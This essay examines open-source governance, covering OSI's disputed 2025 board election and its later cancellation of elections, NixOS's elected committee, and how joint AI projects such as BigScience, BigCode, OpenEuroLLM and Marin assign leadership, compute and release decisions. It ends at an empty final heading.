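OSI's board originally chose its own members. Simon Phipps, a former president, later told the directors that this changed because it had not seemed reasonable for a handful of people to pick the board, and because a large vote would show that OSI represented the various parts of the open-source world. From 2013, individual members voted for some seats, and affiliates, which are non-profits and open-source projects, voted for others. By 2025 each group filled four of the 12 seats and the board filled the other four, according to Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election*.

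These elections were advisory because the bylaws left every appointment to the sitting directors, who could ignore the results. In practice the directors followed them, and OSI's language made the votes sound binding. In an undated notice to members, *Updates to the OSI Board*, OSI said results were "advisory only, rather than binding", but promised that a majority of the board would "still be elected".

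### The reform candidates

In 2024 OSI adopted its Open Source AI Definition, which sets out when an AI system counts as open source. Many critics objected that developers could meet it without releasing their training data. (Debian's withdrawn resolution of 2025 concerned the same question.)

Two of the critics ran for the board in 2025 on a joint platform. Bradley Kuhn worked for the Software Freedom Conservancy, and Richard Fontana was a lawyer at the software company Red Hat and a former OSI director. The *Petition to the Open Source Initiative*, which later called for the full election results, describes repealing the AI definition as the most important of their four proposals. They also wanted to change the agreement that every director signs. Under that agreement, directors were to argue during deliberations but then "support publicly all Board decisions, especially those that do not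 have unanimous consent". Kuhn and Fontana called this a code of silence.

Boards often ask members to respect a decision once the board has made it. But a duty to support every decision in public is awkward for someone elected because of a disagreement. If Kuhn had won a seat, moved to repeal the AI definition and lost, the agreement would have required Kuhn to defend the definition to the people who had voted for Kuhn to repeal it.

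The election had problems before voting began. OSI misstated how many seats each group would fill. A participant in the forum thread *OSI's board of directors in 2025* wrote that without this error, Debian, an affiliate, would have nominated Luke Faraone for an affiliate seat a week earlier. According to the news site FOSS Force, Faraone also opposed the AI definition and decided to run as an individual to avoid competing with Kuhn. Faraone applied late and did not get onto the ballot.

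### Forty-seven hours to sign

Voting closed at 10 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 March 2025. An hour later, OSI emailed the candidates and told them to sign the board agreement by 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before it announced the results. This gave the 11 candidates who were not already directors 47 hours to sign.

During orientation, Fontana had asked whether candidates needed to sign before they won, and Tracy Hinds, the board's chair, had said they did not, according to *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* (Kuhn, 2025). Kuhn wrote shortly before the deadline that several candidates had asked OSI to clarify the new demand in the two days after it was made, but had received no clear answer.

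OSI excluded three candidates. Kuhn and Fontana had returned signed copies of the agreement with the disputed clause struck out or revised. Bentley Hensel had signed the agreement but missed the deadline because he read an email too late.

OSI's leaders gave their side to Open Source Watch. Hinds said that the agreement had existed in its current form for five years and that nobody had previously run while publicly refusing to sign it. Stefano Maffulli, the executive director, said that OSI had heard during the voting that some candidates might not intend to sign. He also rejected Kuhn's claim to have signed, because the altered document was not the one the other candidates and sitting directors had accepted.

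OSI was entitled to make the agreement a condition for its directors, and Kuhn and Fontana knew about it. The timing is much harder to defend, because OSI waited until after people had voted to make signing a condition for counting a candidate's votes, not just for taking a seat. Hensel's exclusion shows the problem most clearly, since nobody has reported that Hensel objected to the agreement.

The exclusions were also unnecessary. Because the vote was advisory, the directors could have published the full count and then refused to appoint any winner who would not sign. That would have been unpopular, but members would have known whom they had recommended and why the board had said no.

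### What the count can and can't show

The directors met on 20 March, and the meeting lasted 45 minutes. They resolved to follow the polls "after excluding the names" of candidates who had not signed in time, according to OSI's *2025-03-20* (2025), the minutes of the meeting. Carlo Piana, a sitting director who was up for reappointment, left the room while the others voted on the affiliate seats. OSI (2025) then published these results:

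| | Affiliates | Individual members |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 2 | 1 |
| Candidates counted | 4 | 5 |
| Ballots | 48 | 159 |
| Valid ballots | 47 | 148 |
| Empty ballots | 1 | 11 |
| Appointed | Carlo Piana, Ruth Suehle | McCoy Smith |

OSI used a version of the single transferable vote. With 47 valid ballots for two affiliate seats, 16 votes were enough to win one. Seventy-five votes were enough to win the individual members' seat.

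Under this method, a removed candidate's ballots can pass to voters' next choices instead of being discarded, but the published result doesn't show how well that candidate did. Suppose 100 members fill one seat and 51 of them rank Rosa first, so she should win. If the organisers remove her name before the count, those 51 ballots go to other candidates, and the published result might be 60 votes for Ali and 40 for Beth. It could be the same if only five people had ranked Rosa first.

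The empty ballots may have come from people who ranked only excluded candidates and so had no say in the result, or they may have been blank from the start. Only the original ballots or the full count could settle this.

The petition asks OSI to publish that count. It doesn't ask OSI to give anyone a seat, and it takes no position on the AI definition. One copy has 71 signatures, including those of the GNOME Foundation (an OSI affiliate), Debian project leader Andreas Tille, former OSI president Allison Randal, and Karl Fogel, who wrote the handbook Producing OSS. The petition quotes the news site LWN's suggestion that a cynic might think OSI had excluded Kuhn or Fontana because they would have won.

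There is no proof of that. The published numbers are consistent with either excluded candidate having won or having lost heavily. The suspicion persists because OSI refuses to release the rest of the numbers. If the excluded candidates lost, OSI is also withholding the best evidence in its own defence.

### From repairing the election to cancelling it

A month after the vote, OSI's directors accepted some of the criticism. In an update to the results, they wrote that they had learned OSI needed to check candidates' eligibility before voting began. From the following year, candidates would sign an agreement when nominated. OSI also promised to explain its voting method and to create better channels for feedback, because it considered elections a poor way for supporters to comment on its decisions.

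Those repairs would have dealt with the dispute over the deadline, but OSI never tried them in an election. On 16 January 2026 the board voted by ten to one not to hold that spring's vote. Josh Berkus was the only director against. Deb Bryant, the interim executive director, had proposed the pause and gave the board three reasons, according to OSI's *2026-01-16 Board Meeting* (2026):

- Only one of the three employees who used to run the elections still worked there, so errors were more likely.
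- OSI was about to hire a permanent executive director, who would find it hard to start during a big change on the board.
- Public elections had not achieved their original purpose, and recent criticism made this a good time to reconsider them.

The public announcement focused mostly on the third reason. OSI (2026) called the elections "performatively democratic while being gameable and representative of only a small group". It stressed that the votes had never been binding and conceded that many people had reasonably expected them to work like ordinary elections. The announcement mentioned "operational strain" but not the loss of staff.

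The complaint about a small group has some support. There were 164 individual votes in 2022, 194 in 2023 and 158 in 2024, according to figures posted in the thread *OSI's board of directors in 2025*, and there were 159 in 2025. The thread also gives a membership of 5,000 for 2024, which would mean a turnout of about 3%. But that total probably includes people with free memberships, who can't vote. Bryant has put the membership at almost 500. If all of those members could vote, turnout in 2025 was about a third, higher than in the Kubernetes election described earlier.

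Bryant has also said that the board has had no directors from Africa, South America or Asia since the elections began. This is a reasonable concern for an organisation that claims to serve the whole world. But the board appointed four of its 12 members and could have chosen people from those regions, so elections alone can't explain their absence.

OSI didn't say who had gamed the elections or how. When 16 votes can win a seat, a small organised group could do it. Rules such as the OpenInfra Foundation's requirement that members join months in advance make this harder without abolishing the vote. OSI is also in an awkward position to call its elections "gameable", because OSI itself made the most serious known intervention in the 2025 election.

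### Directors without an election

The cancellation affected who stayed on the board. In September 2025 the directors had said they usually filled vacant board-appointed seats but left vacant elected seats empty until the next election. At the same meeting they moved Catharina Maracke, whose elected term was about to end, into an appointed seat for another year, according to the Open Source Initiative's minutes.

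In February 2026 the board also let Chris Aniszczyk and Anne-Marie Scott stay until October because there would be no election, according to OSI's *2026-02-20 Board Meeting* (2026). Berkus, who had opposed the cancellation, left when his term ended. The minutes contain no evidence that the directors planned this to remove an opponent, and OSI, short of staff and money, had a practical reason to keep experienced people. Still, sitting directors gained extra time in office from their own decision.

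The board also approved a working group to reconsider how OSI chooses directors. All six initial members were directors, including Scott. In March, the board discussed how to admit outsiders to the group and said it looked forward to working with Berkus there, according to OSI's *2026-03-20 Board Meeting* (2026). OSI (2026) then ran a survey on how it should select directors. Individual answers were confidential to the group unless respondents asked otherwise.

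The group was supposed to make its recommendations by September 2026. *Evolving How OSI Is Supervised* (OSI, 2026), an update published on 2 December, describes the aim as transparent governance that fits both the bylaws and the needs of the open-source world. These two requirements may conflict, because under the bylaws as they stood in January, the board made the final decision on every seat. Members could gain a binding vote only if the board gave up some of that power.

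### NixOS elects a committee

NixOS had the opposite starting point. Its contributors demanded elections because they no longer trusted the existing leaders.

The immediate cause was sponsorship by Anduril, an American weapons company. The organisers of the project's 2023 conference dropped Anduril as a sponsor after protests. In 2024 a North American conference accepted its sponsorship, and the argument resumed and soon widened to who had the authority to decide such things. In April 2024 critics published an open letter calling on Eelco Dolstra, who created the underlying Nix software, to leave the board of the NixOS Foundation. They accused Dolstra of undermining people who were supposed to have authority over moderation and other parts of the project. Dolstra stepped down from the board at the end of the month.

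An appointed assembly then wrote a constitution, and in autumn 2024 contributors elected a seven-member steering committee. This replaced informal authority with an elected body, as many of the critics had wanted.

The election did not end the conflict over moderation. In September 2025 five moderators resigned and alleged that the new committee was interfering in their work. The complaint resembled the one against Dolstra, although the people accused this time had been elected.

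There is a good case for involving the committee to some extent. The moderators could silence or remove contributors, and nobody had elected them. If moderators treat people unfairly, an elected committee is an obvious place to complain. But moderators may also have to handle complaints about committee members or their supporters. If the committee can question any individual ruling, it can protect its friends, and moderators may suspect it of doing so even when it has acted fairly.

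Contributors also argued about a committee member's employment in the defence industry. An employer cap would not help here, because it applies regardless of what the employer does. Python's rule on abstaining would fit the problem better. The member could serve but could not vote on, say, whether to accept sponsorship from that employer. This would not satisfy people who think nobody from the industry should hold office, but they could put that view to the voters.

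NixOS held another election in November 2025, which gave contributors a regular way to judge the committee after the resignations. OSI's members had no such way to judge their board in 2026. But the election could not by itself settle how much independence moderators should have. The project also continued to have difficulties with delegation: the core team for Nixpkgs, its collection of software packages, came to an end in 2026.

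### When voters advise and when they decide

As long as a board follows every recommendation, members can hardly tell an advisory election from a binding one. The difference matters only when the board dislikes the result, and by then many members will believe they have a right the bylaws never gave them. One participant in OSI's forum saw no major fault that would have affected the 2025 outcome, but thought the word "election" was easy to misunderstand. The participant recommended telling voters plainly that the board makes the appointments, and having candidates sign an agreement when they enter the race.

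Clearer wording would help, but it wouldn't give the board a reason to take an unwelcome recommendation seriously. The PHP Foundation requires its directors to explain in public why they reject its advisory board's recommendations, and that rule would help more. A similar rule at OSI would have led to a public count, a decision and an explanation.

Binding elections avoid this dispute because the winners take their seats by right. They still need eligibility rules, and somebody has to apply them before the vote. The Open Source Hardware Association, whose members elect its board, linked to its board agreement in the call for candidates (Seidle, 2026, *2026-2028 Board Nominations*). Anyone who objected could say so before the vote.

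After OSI announced the pause, a reader commenting on LWN's *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle* (2026) objected to OSI's description of elections as an experiment. The reader pointed out that Debian had been holding binding elections for almost as long as OSI had existed, and that other projects had done so too. Ian Kelling, the president of the Free Software Foundation, replied that Debian elects a leader rather than the board of an American charity, and that OSI's system was unusual for such a charity.

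Kelling is right that the two jobs differ. A director has legal duties to the organisation, and a popular candidate might be bad at them. But American charities can hold binding elections. Members of the Python Software Foundation and the Apache Software Foundation elect their directors. Other readers mentioned Software in the Public Interest, a charity that holds money and property for Debian and other projects. Its members elect the board too, although one reader said it rarely has more candidates than seats.

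Kuhn, who ran for OSI's board, is also sceptical about copying Debian. Kuhn admires its system but thinks nobody has reproduced it, and blames the small number of voters in most open-source organisations. Size can't be the whole explanation, since only 74 people voted in Python's last council election, fewer than half the number of individuals who voted at OSI. Python's voters work on the same software, while OSI's individual voters mainly shared a membership and were choosing people to represent the whole open-source world. An electorate like OSI's is easier to join, and it is harder to decide who should belong to it.

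The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, is a closer comparison with OSI. It has also combined seats chosen by affiliates, the wider community and the board. A former candidate wrote in the same LWN discussion that this system had caused repeated controversies. After elections went badly, the candidate wrote, the foundation held several consultations on changing the system, only some of which produced good results.

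### Who checks the people in charge

OSI's directors decided the consequences of missing the deadline, ruled that an altered agreement didn't count, and kept the full results private. Two of the three people affected were campaigning against the directors' policy. Piana's absence from one vote dealt with a personal conflict of interest, but the whole board had one too.

Someone outside the board could have decided who was eligible and published the count. Debian comes close to this arrangement. Its secretary runs the votes and settles disputes about what the constitution means, and the project leader can't act alone to replace the secretary. In Python, the outgoing council appoints the person who runs the next election. This has caused no comparable trouble, but it relies on the council choosing someone its critics also trust.

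At NixOS the main problem arose between elections. Voters can eventually remove a bad committee, but that comes too late to help a moderator who is under pressure now. One solution is to give moderators the same independence that Debian gives the delegates who decide on membership. A steering committee could appoint moderators for fixed terms and set general policy, but it could not change the outcome of a particular case. Appeals would go to a small panel whose members hold no other office.

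This has drawbacks. A project needs enough willing people to fill another panel, and conduct cases are unpleasant work, as Python's council members said during their own dispute. The panel could also make mistakes, which contributors will struggle to spot if its deliberations are confidential. A yearly report with the number of cases, the penalties and the successful appeals would help without identifying anyone.

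### Why two cases can't give a failure rate

OSI and NixOS are well known partly because their disputes were so bitter, while uneventful elections attract little attention. In November 2026 openSUSE, another operating system project, elected three people to its board. *openSUSE Board Election 2026 Results* (Kocman, 2026) announced the winners the morning after voting closed. At the Open Source Geospatial Foundation, 285 of 468 charter members voted in 2025 (OSGeo, 2025), and five directors took office.

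To estimate how often elections fail, a researcher would need a list of all open-source projects that hold them and a definition of failure that doesn't depend on news coverage. Cases chosen because they went wrong can't show the failure rate, since all of them are failures. Counting projects with no public disputes as successes could be just as misleading, since some have no contested seats and others may have unhappy members who leave without complaining.

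Even OSI's own record is hard to interpret. Only the last of its 13 yearly elections led to a crisis of this kind, a failure rate of about 8%, but the board had the power to ignore the voters in all 13. That power may have caused so little trouble for 12 years because no candidates had challenged the board's main policy on a joint platform. If so, the system failed the first time it faced such a challenge, and the 12 earlier elections are weak evidence that it can handle one.

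## What the governance documents of joint AI projects say

BigScience, BigCode, OpenEuroLLM and Marin are among the best-known attempts to build language models in the open. In their published accounts of how they work, none of the four describes a way for contributors to elect the people who decide on releases or to vote leaders out. Contributors can join working groups, raise objections and give advice. Most of the people in charge started the project, employ its staff or supply its computers.

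BigScience began in January 2021 and released its model, BLOOM, in July 2022. Its successor, BigCode, started that September and trained the StarCoder models, which write code. OpenEuroLLM is an EU-funded consortium building models for all official EU languages. Marin, which two researchers started at Stanford University in 2024, finished pre-training its largest model on 5 November 2026, as Dial reported in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026). That model has 535 billion weights and uses 23 billion at a time.

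### Who leads, and who put them there

According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the BigScience project began with conversations between Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face and representatives of GENCI and IDRIS, the public bodies that built and run the French supercomputer Jean Zay. Wolf became the project's general chair.

BigScience's scientific steering committee was very different from Python's. It included all the project's participants, about 260 people when BigScience described its committees. Members could comment on any scientific or organisational question, but their advice was explicitly non-binding, so the project was less democratic than the committee's name and size might suggest.

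An organisation committee, made up of working groups, took the practical decisions. Each group was responsible for a topic such as data, engineering or evaluation. Any member of the steering committee could propose a new group, and anyone with some time and some interest or expertise could ask to join one. The number of groups grew from 10 to 30, each with at least one chair. Akiki and colleagues report that the organisers looked for chairs from different backgrounds and asked participants what would make it easier for them to serve, but don't mention any elections for the role.

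BigCode began with a conversation in Utrecht between Wolf and Harm de Vries, a researcher at the software company ServiceNow. ServiceNow and Hugging Face then signed a research collaboration agreement that set the terms on which others could take part. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes a steering committee led jointly by de Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face, with a core team of six, three from each company. An employer cap would make little sense here, because the project was a joint venture between two employers. BigCode's *Organization* page still describes a steering committee led by the two companies.

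By May 2023 BigCode had 675 participants, about a third of them in the United States. Applicants needed a professional research background and time to contribute. Participants could join any working group, but needed the steering committee's approval to start and lead a new one.

OpenEuroLLM's members are organisations. After its first year it had 20 partners, including universities, companies and supercomputing centres, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and AMD Silo AI, part of the chip maker AMD, co-leads it. The EU's Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform lists the participants on its *OpenEuroLLM* page.

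People from outside the consortium have a place on OpenEuroLLM's Open Strategic Partnership Board. Its members are to include people from the open-source community, legal experts and former developers of other models, according to *OpenEuroLLM* (Hajič, 2025), a presentation by the project's coordinator. The website of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, describes cooperation with this board and with open-source communities as part of how OpenEuroLLM will ensure that its models are fully open. But the board's role is advisory, so it can't ensure openness if the partners disagree with it.

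Partners in EU-funded projects normally sign a consortium agreement, which often creates a general assembly with one vote per partner. If OpenEuroLLM has such an assembly, its votes belong to institutions, and a researcher at a partner university would have a say only through the university's representative.

Another partnership of institutions, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre, released Apertus in 2025. The list of partners does not show which of them had the final say over the release.

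Marin has moved from being a loose academic project towards having a single employer. David Hall and Percy Liang created it at Stanford, and for some time it had one full-time worker. In 2025 it joined Open Athena, a non-profit that aims to bring advanced AI to universities. A year later it had ten full-time staff, according to the *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). Open Athena employs all of Marin's full-time engineers, according to its *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

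Marin's public profile still invites anyone who shares its vision to join and contribute. But the project now resembles a non-profit laboratory that welcomes volunteers more than a partnership of equals. David Siegel, the chairman of Open Athena, is also one of its four founders.

### Reaching a decision before the computer time runs out

BigScience tried to make decisions by consensus. Before going ahead, a group was supposed to address the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise. The chairs held regular calls and were responsible for telling other groups about decisions that might affect them. Most discussion took place in writing so that people in different time zones could take part, and by default all participants could read the working documents.

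BigScience's organisers have to do more than they would under Apache's lazy consensus, because they must find the people with concerns instead of treating silence as agreement. But Apache also has voting rules for persistent disagreements, and Akiki and colleagues describe no equivalent at BigScience.

BigScience had access to the Jean Zay supercomputer for a limited time, so the training data had to be ready by a fixed date. Ideally, participants would have worked out how to govern the data first, then looked for sources, then cleaned and analysed the text, but they had to do much of this in parallel.

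When consensus in BigScience was too slow to meet a deadline, Hugging Face often stepped in with its own resources. Two of its employees managed the programme, one full-time and one part-time. Akiki and colleagues write that it is "far from certain" that BigScience would have achieved what it did without such help.

This doesn't show that Hugging Face overruled anyone, and its staff may have spent most of their time arranging meetings and chasing people for unfinished work. But volunteers with other jobs are rarely available at the last minute, and whoever finishes an urgent task makes many small choices along the way. A project can therefore give all its participants equal standing and still depend heavily on the one partner with paid staff.

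BigScience probably came closest to a vote of all participants when it adopted its ethical charter, which set out the project's shared values. Participants debated drafts in meetings and written comments, and the organisers then used a questionnaire to adopt the latest version. The questionnaire let people without time for the debates take part, but it left less room to discuss individual points.

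BigCode had a clearer procedure for disputes. If the participants couldn't settle one, the leader of the working group arranged further discussion. The steering committee broke ties as a last resort. Python's steering council also has the final say in disputes, but Python's developers can replace the council.

The procedure also covered only ties among participants. The governance card has no rule for disagreements between ServiceNow and Hugging Face, although their collaboration agreement may have had one. When a project has two equal partners, such a rule matters more than a tie-breaker for working groups.

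Marin has the most detailed written procedure for individual experiments. Marin's guidelines for developers set out these steps:

1. Someone opens a public page for the experiment, explaining what they want to change and predicting the result.
2. They submit the code, run a very small test and do a dry run of the full experiment to estimate its cost.
3. Reviewers examine the code and the test results.
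4. If the reviewers approve, the full experiment runs, and its results go on the same public page.

A joint project that has to divide computing time among its members could copy this process almost unchanged. Reviewers know the estimated computing time before the project uses any, and a researcher who has published a prediction can't quietly change it after seeing the result.

The guidelines are less clear about authority. They don't specify who can approve an expensive run or what happens if reviewers disagree. Marin's rules for contributors tell some newcomers to contact a maintainer but don't explain how anyone becomes one. For the 535-billion-weight model, Hall credits Larry Dial with the design choice and the run's final specification, and Will Held with the experiments that settled the training data mixture. Readers can therefore find out who did the work, which is unusual for a large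 model, but not what rule gave them the authority to decide.

### The supercomputer's veto

One group at BigScience, a second steering committee, did have a formal veto. It represented the stakeholders in Jean Zay, the project's main public computer. With a two-thirds majority, it could block the organisation committee's decisions about how BigScience used the machine and what data passed through it.

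If the infrastructure committee had nine members, a veto would have needed six votes, and any four members could have prevented one. A single official therefore couldn't have held up the training run. At Apache, by contrast, one committee member can veto a code change.

The scope of the veto was as important as the majority. The infrastructure committee had to make sure that BigScience followed the rules of a public computer and benefited its usual users. It could presumably have stopped participants from loading a dataset they had no right to process, or from using the machine for something outside the grant. Its written powers didn't cover the choice of languages, the licence or the release decision. Treating the finished weights as data passing through the machine when they were copied off it seems a strained reading of a rule about data and use.

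The membership of BigScience's infrastructure committee could have changed if the project had switched to another supercomputer or added one that supplied a significant number of hours. A compute provider could thus gain representation by supplying hours, much as a company can buy a seat on the PyTorch Foundation's board. But a PyTorch board member votes on the whole foundation's budget, while BigScience's committee could only block certain uses of the computer. This limited veto suits a joint project better than an ordinary board seat because it protects a provider's legitimate interest in its own machine without giving it control of the model.

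The other projects gave their compute providers different kinds of influence:

- At BigCode, the two companies that led the steering committee also owned or ran the computing clusters. There was no separate provider to restrain.
- At OpenEuroLLM, five centres from EuroHPC, the European network of public supercomputers, are partners in the project. It still has to apply for computing time. Hajič reported 3 million GPU hours on a machine in Italy for May to November 2025 and another 1.5 million on LUMI. (A GPU is the kind of processor on which developers usually train models.)
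- At Marin, computing time came first from Google and more recently from the foundation of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and Lori Huang.

OpenEuroLLM's computing hours come in fixed allocations, so the people who award them can affect what it trains next without sitting on any of its committees. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a further allocation, which its technical lead said would let the project continue and expand its work. This shows how much the project depends on each award.

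Marin's donors don't appear to have a veto, and Open Athena mentions no conditions in its announcement of the Huangs' gift. But the gift still affected the team's work. Hall writes that the team had to move its entire training system from Google's chips to Nvidia's. Nvidia benefits when more researchers write software for its chips, whatever the Huangs' reasons for giving.

The available hardware and time also affected the model's design. Marin had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips from mid-July and wanted the best model it could make by December. Dial allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. The main consideration in choosing a design was how much of the chips' capacity the team could use, ahead of how efficiently the design learned or how fast the finished model would run. Dial also preferred a design close to those Marin had already trained successfully, since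 a failed run would have been hard to repeat in time.

These were sensible engineering choices, and an elected committee might well have made the same ones. But they show that a project may have little left to vote on once it has accepted a particular machine for a particular period. To influence such choices, contributors need a say before the project accepts the offer.

### Who decides on release

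BigScience's participants put a lot of effort into the terms of BLOOM's release. They wanted to let researchers everywhere examine the model and to prevent harmful uses. According to *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022), their first idea was a licence forbidding commercial use.

The participants gave up the idea of restricting commercial use because it was hard to define, and because whether a use was commercial often had little to do with whether it was harmful. For example, a hospital might pay for a harmless tool, while someone could run a harassment campaign for free. They instead wrote a "responsible AI" licence, which allows commercial use but forbids particular applications.

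The list of forbidden applications drew on scientific evidence, the opinions of participants from different disciplines, the draft of the EU's AI Act, and BLOOM's model card, which describes how the model works and what it is unsuitable for. Working groups on ethics and law, the model card, and evaluation coordinated the effort.

Jernite and colleagues explain clearly why the licence changed, but not who gave the final approval. The consensus procedure suggests that the working groups settled it among themselves. It is unclear who could have published the model, or stopped its release, if one group had still objected on release day.

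Jernite and colleagues describe BigScience's licence as a legal tool to "assert community control" over misuse. But BigScience never became a legal entity, so the community presumably could not sue as a group if someone broke the terms. Whichever person or company held the rights would have to sue instead.

BigScience's organisers considered setting up an organisation but decided against it, because it would have taken too long and because employees of AI companies could join an informal project without getting formal permission from their managers. The informal structure made it harder for companies with cautious legal departments to take part, and BigScience couldn't pay its contributors or cover expenses other than computing. The AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 180 organisations that works on open AI, incorporated in June 2025 as two non-profits, a research and education lab and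 a separate association for technology and advocacy. It said it did this partly to raise more money (AI Alliance, 2025). A legal entity can enforce a licence and employ people, but US law doesn't require either kind of non-profit to let contributors elect its directors.

BigCode also chose a licence with restrictions, which lets anyone use StarCoder for free except for certain purposes. Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must pass on the same or similar restrictions and include documentation at least as good as the original. The steering committee was responsible for the project's publication goals, so it probably had the final say on release, though the governance card doesn't describe the decision.

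BigCode made a bad release less likely by publishing a smaller model first. SantaCoder, with 1.1 billion weights, came out in December 2022 under version 0.1 of BigCode's licence. The 15.5-billion-weight StarCoder models followed in May 2023 under version 1.0. The smaller release let the project test its licence and its tools for tracing code before it published something more capable. Any joint project could do the same, whether or not it holds elections.

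In his presentation on OpenEuroLLM, Hajič writes that models will be "released based on evaluation results", but he does not name who will decide. Evaluation results can inform a release decision, but someone still has to make it. If a model did well in German and French but badly in Maltese, one partner might want to publish it at once, and another might want to wait until it works in every official language.

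At Marin, Open Athena appears to control the release of model weights. Feuer reports in *Post-Training in the Open* (2026) that Open Athena released Snowball, a model with 67 billion weights, in October 2026 and put the weights on its own Hugging Face account. Marin's volunteers may have had much informal influence over when and how that happened, but whoever controls the account makes the final decision about whether a file goes online.

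| Project | Who leads | Contributors' part | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | General chair and the chairs of working groups | Join groups, object, give non-binding advice | Working groups wrote the licence; no named final approver |
| BigCode | Steering committee led by two companies | Join groups, take disputes to the committee | Probably the steering committee, which set publication goals |
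| OpenEuroLLM | Consortium of 20 organisations | Work for a partner, or advise from outside | Based on evaluation results; no named judge in Hajič's slides |
| Marin | Staff of Open Athena | Propose experiments and submit code | Open Athena published Snowball |

Judging from their documents, none of these projects tried elections, so their absence doesn't show that elections would fail. Practical circumstances might also explain why organisers didn't consider elections. BigScience lasted about a year and a half, barely longer than one term on Python's steering council. Its membership grew from about 260 to more than 1,200 registered people, so a committee elected near the start would have been chosen by less than a quarter of those who eventually signed up.

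Those reasons apply less to Marin, which has been running for two years and plans further models. They also don't explain why so few of the documents state who can authorise a release. A project can state this in one sentence without holding an election, and contributors need to know it before they can object to a decision.

So far the lack of clarity has probably done little harm. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of a similar size, so its release made few new capabilities available. Informal decisions may work less well for a model close to the frontier, whose release some contributors might seriously oppose.

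### BigCode's bill and Marin's logbook

BigCode published a rough account of what its models cost, in working time and computing as well as cash:

| Contribution | Amount | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Training StarCoderBase, the main model | 320,256 GPU hours | Hugging Face |
| Training SantaCoder | 14,284 GPU hours | ServiceNow |
| Employees' time | Six full-time workers for the length of the project | Both companies |
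| Volunteers' time | At least as much as the employees' | Participants |
| Payments for labelling private information | $39,000 | Hugging Face |
| Venue and hospitality for a meetup | About $6,000 | ServiceNow |

StarCoderBase trained on 512 GPUs, so its 320,256 GPU hours took about 26 days. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, the main training run would be worth about $640,000. If each employee cost $200,000 a year and the project lasted seven months, the employees' time would be worth $700,000. The two cash items, which are what an ordinary financial statement would cover, come to $45,000, or roughly 3% of the total.

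The disclosure doesn't split the employees' time between the two companies. The GPU hours are for training, so they probably leave out much of the earlier experimentation. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the figure for volunteers' hours is a guess at the minimum. The governance card attributes the larger cluster to Hugging Face but calculates the carbon emissions for an Amazon Web Services site, so Amazon seems to have been the underlying supplier, on terms that aren't in the card.

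Readers can use the figures to compare what each company contributed with the power it had. The hosts supplied almost all the computing and at most about half of the labour, and they led the steering committee. Whether that was fair to the volunteers is debatable.

Marin publishes much more about its technical work. Outsiders can follow a training run live, read the discussion behind each experiment, and download the code, the data recipe and snapshots of the model. Before training the 535-billion-parameter model, the team published a prediction of its performance, based on runs 300 times smaller. Predictions for two earlier models had been accurate to within 1%.

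The public record documents mistakes. Dial describes a fault that occurred about once in 10,000 steps in one run out of ten, and links to the page where the team worked out the cause. Someone deciding whether to trust the model can learn more from this account than from a list of committee members.

A live record also gives people the early notice they need to use a power like Debian's to suspend a decision. Marin's contributors can see a model coming months before it is ready, but they have no written right to suspend its release. If Marin adopted such a right, its members would be better placed to use it than those of almost any other project.

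Open Athena's announcement doesn't give the value of the Huangs' gift, but Dial's figures allow an estimate. If all 768 chips had run for the planned 80 days, they would have used nearly 1.5 million chip hours. The project is very open about how it uses its computing time but less open about the terms on which it receives it. BigCode's organisers, by contrast, provided a summary of who paid for what that an outsider could read in five minutes.

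### Letting programmers take their code out

The people with the strongest claim on an AI model may not be contributors to the project that built it. BigCode trained its models on The Stack, a collection of public GitHub code written mostly by programmers who took no part in the project. An election among BigCode's participants would have given those programmers no say.

BigCode gave them a limited right to refuse. It began by choosing code whose licences allow almost any use and don't require credit to the author, because a model can't reliably credit the source of what it produces. Many of those authors had picked their licences before anyone was training large models on code, however, so the organisers did not treat a licence as full consent. They added an opt-out process:

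1. A programmer enters a GitHub username into a tool called "Am I in The Stack", which lists any of their projects in the dataset.
2. If they want a project removed, the tool gives them a link to send a request through GitHub. This takes two clicks for someone already logged in.
3. BigCode checks automatically that the request comes from the account that owns the project.
4. It records the request and leaves the code out of future versions of the dataset.

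A single programmer has the right to remove a project without the steering committee's agreement, even if all 675 participants want to keep it. For someone mainly concerned with their own work, this right is worth more than one vote in a large electorate.

The opt-out process was limited partly by its timing. BigCode released the first version of The Stack on 27 October 2022 and opened the process 19 days later, so the first users could download code before its authors could object. The version used for StarCoder left out projects whose owners had asked by February 2023. Requests made in March were too late, because nobody knows how to reliably remove particular information from a trained model's weights.

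Opting out of BigCode's dataset, The Stack, may not remove all of an author's code. Open-source licences let people copy code into their own projects, and the original author can't opt those copies out. Only the owner of a GitHub project can request its removal, so a person who wrote half of someone else's project can't withdraw that half. People had also downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023. The terms of use require them to switch to the latest version, but BigCode has to rely on them to do it.

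Only 44 people had opted out by the time BigCode processed the data for StarCoder. This may be because few people minded, which interviews and workshops with 50 people support to some extent. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. But they were mainly from North America and Europe, and BigCode's members recruited them through organisations and events devoted to open data and similar causes, where enthusiasm for sharing is probably above average.

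The low number of opt-outs could equally mean that few programmers had heard of the tool. BigCode publicised it, but most people with code on GitHub don't follow announcements about training data. Some of those who did opt out said they should have been asked first, or that it was unfair to use their work without paying them. To find out how common those views are, BigCode would have needed to contact a random sample of the programmers whose code is in the dataset.

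BigCode also had to handle private information in the code, such as passwords and email addresses. It paid 1,399 people in 35 countries to label examples, trained a program on those labels and used it to mask such details before training StarCoder. The organisers did this without waiting for individual requests, which makes sense because a person whose password is in someone else's code is unlikely to know it.

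A joint project could combine the two approaches by removing the most sensitive material by default and letting people withdraw the rest. It could improve on BigCode's version by opening the opt-out process before publishing any data and announcing the deadline for requests before each training run.

### What organisers leave out

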